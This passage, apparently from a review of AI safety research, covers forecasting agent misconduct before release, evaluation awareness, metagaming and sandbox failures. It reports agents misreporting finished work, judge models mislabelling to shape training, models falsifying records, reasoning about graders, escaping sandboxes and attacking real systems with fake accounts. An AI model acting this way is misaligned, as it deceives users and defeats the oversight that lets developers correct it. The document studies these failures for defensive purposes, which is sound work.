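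In another simulation, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to remove a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself from the company's records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some runs, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and warned investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues argue that the agent should simply have refused to help. Correcting an agent only for helping with fraud might therefore push it towards acting on its own.

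The researchers searched for failures on purpose and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in real use or which company's models are safest. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. But the failures show that good results on the older blackmail tests leave many other situations unexamined.

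One failure matters to anyone who uses a language model to correct an agent. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused a task on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judging models in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

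Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74% of the time. When told in the prompt that the "compliant" label would instead discourage the behaviour, they mislabelled 17% and 3% of the same transcripts. In their written reasoning, the judges often acknowledged the refusal, then argued that an honest label would train away good behaviour. Models from other companies mislabelled at most 14% of the transcripts, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about.

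A simulated user that corrects a booking agent is in a similar position, since its feedback also decides what the agent learns. Stricter definitions reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, mainly because it often declined to give a label. Leaving out the sentence about how developers would use the labels helped less, and Mythos Preview still got 28% wrong.

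## Observations of deployed agents and reports of incidents

Lynch and colleagues counted how often agents misbehaved in invented workplaces, but they couldn't say how often the same agents would misbehave in real ones. A company that runs a widely used product can measure both. OpenAI published two such studies in 2026. One forecasts a new model's misconduct from old conversations, and the other compares models' results in safety tests with their conduct in similar real situations.

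### Forecasting a release from old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the forecasting method, Deployment Simulation, in June. The details come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Two of the team, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, also worked on the earlier experiment in which a booking assistant learned to lie to simulated customers. The method has five steps:

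1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, looks for each known kind. The rate it finds is the forecast.
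5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

One study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misconduct, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

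People in real conversations write for their own reasons, so replaying those conversations avoids the problem of simulated users who are too polite or too forthcoming. A developer who has corrected a booking agent in a simulator could test it before release by replaying last month's customer conversations, to see whether it stays honest with customers who had no part in its training.

### How close the forecasts came

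The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how the model had behaved in real use. OpenAI had already released the model by then, and the forecasts relied on a software update that came after the release. For the earlier models, the researchers made their forecasts in hindsight.

A company deciding on a release will want to know whether each kind of misconduct will become more or less common. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). An older method, which tests each model on real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, was correct in 7. All 13 were cases that both methods covered and where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Thirteen is a small sample, and a method that is right only 64% of the time would get at least 12 right about once in 40 attempts. Across all tracked categories, Deployment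 Simulation was correct 84% of the time.

Forecasts of the rate itself were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35, about 21 times the forecast. This error is worrying for a booking service, because its developer wants to predict false accounts of tool calls.

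Deployment Simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories, which included 8 of the 11 where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold and only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI emphasises the categories with larger changes because a company most needs warning of those, but nobody knows before the release which categories they will be.

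To find the source of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any difference from its real behavior had to come from the simulator. This is the kind of mismatch that ε stands for in the Tε bound. They also compared this run with one based on the previous model's conversations, to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote. The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software that ran it for users, which they have since fixed.

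The audit for unlisted misconduct has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release. They consider this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

### What replay leaves out

Replay can't measure behaviour that is too rare to turn up in the sample. In OpenAI's experiments, the limit was about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about ten times a month in a service that handles 100 million conversations in that time. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the bias. This would still miss failures that depend on a new ability or tool that the old conversations never required.

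Replay also can't show how a conversation would have continued if the new model had changed its course. Suppose the current booking agent reports failures honestly and its successor claims success. Replay catches the successor's first false claim, but it can't show how the successor would treat a customer it had already misled, because the recorded conversations include no such customer. The expert records that DAgger adds to have a similar gap, since they don't include the situations that the learner's own mistakes would lead to.

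In preliminary experiments, the researchers got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for ordinary chat, but an agent that works through dozens of steps has many more chances to diverge from the recorded path.

Users may also bring harder tasks to a more capable model, or different tasks after a product change. The graders often need to read a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so a model that reasoned less openly could make the forecasts look better than they should.

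### Replaying agents that use tools

A recorded conversation doesn't come with a working copy of the tools. If the new agent's calls go through to the real systems, the test could cause the very harm that it is supposed to predict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues therefore had a language model invent the tools' replies, as in some of the training simulators described earlier. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

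- the original run, so that a repeated call gets the same reply as before
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where commands that need nothing from outside can actually run
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

The original run is useful partly because it preserves the tool failures. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often bring out misconduct, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make agents seem better behaved than they are.

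Another language model then judged which runs were real and which were simulated. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 12% of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, while also strengthening the judge, and a difference that a language model misses might still affect an agent. As a more direct check, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding runs, and it misbehaved at rates close to those in its real use. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

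This is the best evidence so far that a simulator can imitate an agent's real working conditions closely enough to predict its behavior. The method depends on detailed records of how people already use a similar agent, which a developer building their first booking agent wouldn't have. The original run also becomes less useful when the new agent takes very different steps from the old one.

### Forecasts from public conversations

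Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried using public ones instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 from WildChat, the public collection that Suh and colleagues used to train their simulated user. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

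The forecasts were still useful for ordinary chat. In the main study, their average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would get 50%. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use.

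It did far worse on six kinds of misconduct associated with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Old chats are therefore a poor substitute for records of agents at work for someone who wants to know whether a booking agent will report failures honestly.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, an organisation that investigates AI systems. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. Around 2% of them contained severe cases of overstating success, and around 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent told the user that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

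### Worse in tests than in real use

Deployment Simulation takes its situations from real use, whereas most safety tests and training simulators invent them. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how much this matters in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the tests.

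People who worry about such tests usually expect a model to behave better in them than in deployment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, describes experiments on OpenAI's o3 model. The model took more covert harmful actions when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test and fewer when they increased it, so a model like that would look safer in a simulator than it is.

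Hsu and Arnesen's further experiments help explain the difference. When they told an agent only that it was in a test, its results didn't change significantly. When they also told it what the test measured, its results changed a great deal, and naming a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from naming the true one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

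A booking agent with a customer's card details might get a warning not to charge the card without approval. It may ignore the warning if it thinks it is being tested on whether it can finish a booking, but it will probably stop if it thinks the test is whether it respects limits. With a real customer, it may just respond to the warning without assuming it is being tested.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports similar evidence from a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Among the occasions when the model mentioned being tested, its rate of compliance with the user's request was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries.

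An apparent counterexample may also fit this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Because the line told the model both that it was being tested and roughly what the test measured, the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

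The tests may also be harder than the real situations, since people who write safety tests look for difficult cases. *A framework for eval awareness* points out that a test can fail to reproduce real behaviour even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. That could account for part of the gap between tests and real use, but it wouldn't explain why results changed when only the stated purpose was different.

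OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately look for failures. It discusses evaluation awareness as a problem for the fixed tests and places Deployment Simulation under monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) sets out a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

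### Reasoning about the grader

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers use a broader term, "metagaming", for reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that aren't part of the task as presented. For example, a booking agent shows evaluation awareness if it infers that its customer is probably a program. Reasoning about whether anyone will check the log is metagaming, and the agent could do this even with a real customer.

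Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often both occur in GPT-5.2's conversations, using separate copies of the model as judges.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge takes the conversation for a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

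Replayed conversations look real to the model because nearly everything in them is real. The model can often recognize invented tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. A simulator with a made-up airline and a role-played customer probably resembles the last column more than the second.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks metagaming through a part of o3's training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 21%, even though none of these tests were part of the training. Metagaming also rose in tests of ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

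Incentives seemed to matter more. In one test, the researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. During training, it reasoned more and more about being tested. In a second version, where a low score would prevent its release, this reasoning did not increase.

Later alignment training didn't reliably remove metagaming. In an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62% of runs to 58%. In a task that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 55% to 3%, and misconduct fell from 95% to 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the second task stopped thinking about oversight or may have only stopped writing those thoughts down.

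Metagaming is a particular problem for correction in a simulator. When a user objects to a false claim, the agent learns about both what customers want and what the grader rewards. An agent that already thinks about graders can satisfy every correction by adjusting its guess about the reward. It will then behave well wherever it expects someone to check. In real use, it might conclude that a conversation with a privacy-conscious customer leaves no log and stop being honest there, like Cautious, whose honesty depends on what the grader can see.

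Metagaming seems to be rare in deployed models. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. Those figures count only reasoning that the model wrote down, and there are signs that written reasoning isn't enough to detect it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios like the blackmail tests. Most almost never mentioned being tested, so the paper looked for awareness in the models' internal activity.

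Anthropic uses a similar approach. In 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit overstates or understates the model's safety.

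Developers could test how far a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behavior changes. Stating the new information in the prompt is unreliable because models can disbelieve it. OpenAI has therefore developed a method called Contrastive SDF (synthetic document fine-tuning). Researchers train two copies of a model on matching sets of documents that imply opposite things about what the grader prefers. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, the difference shows how far the model follows the grader. A developer could apply this method to a booking agent after correction. If the agent reports failures for the customer's sake, both copies should keep reporting them.

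Some models have acted on their knowledge of a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and obtained the protected answers. METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than those of any other public model it had tested in the same way.

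### Sandboxes that didn't hold

In July 2026, agents under test acted on other people's systems outside the tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be to learn how the evaluation scored them, an interest in graders that Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found in written reasoning.

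Mistakes in a simulator are harmless only if the agent can't affect anything outside it, and a sandbox that contains one agent may not contain a later one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test, based on a public competition, of a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to share its results only on the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules asked entrants to publish theirs. The model got around its sandbox and published its results, whereas earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

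OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but several competitors had already seen it and used the idea in their own. The harm was slight, if it was harm at all, but restarting the simulator could not undo the effect. The case also suggests that a simulated user who always praises an agent for overcoming obstacles could teach it to treat the sandbox's limits as obstacles too.

The other July case occurred during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had left internet access on and switched cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

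The institute replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked because it took everything for an exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attack. Yet when the institute asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. So a developer can't count on an agent to be careful merely because its instructions state that the consequences are real, or because it gives the right answer when asked.

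The replay doesn't show whether the model believed the statement. It may have doubted it, as OpenAI's researchers expect models to doubt claims about a grader. The practical conclusion for a developer is much the same either way, because an agent may carry habits from a simulator into real use without believing that anything has changed. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. As with the falsified logs, they could have behaved better because their values had improved or because they were better at guessing that they were in a test.

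Published guidance has started to treat the test environment as a source of danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, starting with sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It has also begun to publish reports of individual incidents, starting with six that accompanied *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) in September.

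A booking simulator would be easier to seal than a laboratory for long-running research agents, since it needs no working payment details or internet access. But one of the four aids that made OpenAI's simulated tools convincing was read-only access to real services. Each such connection makes the simulator a better guide to real use and also gives a persistent agent another place to look for a way out.

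### A release that tests stopped

Tests can be good enough to act on even if they don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since said its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

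Nobody can check that decision the way OpenAI checks its forecasts, because a model that stays in the laboratory has no real customers. Hsu and Arnesen's results don't rule out that GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved better in use than in the tests. But a needless delay costs a company money, while releasing a model too early would harm its users, so it seems reasonable to take a bad test result more seriously than a good one.

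OpenAI's long-running model showed several kinds of misconduct in internal use that the existing tests had missed. The company had limited the number of users and was monitoring them, so it could withdraw access quickly. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that watches whole runs instead of single actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and what they missed was minor. For many simulators, progress on tests has not been shown to make conduct safer in real use, but OpenAI found that progress on the tests built from incidents did.

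Building new tests from observed misconduct can hide the failures that remain, as can training close to the test. The new tests cover only misconduct that somebody noticed, so repeated rounds may favour models that misbehave only where nobody is looking, a danger that Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise themselves. To detect this, a developer would need a check independent of the monitors, such as a report from a customer who arrived at the airport and had no ticket.
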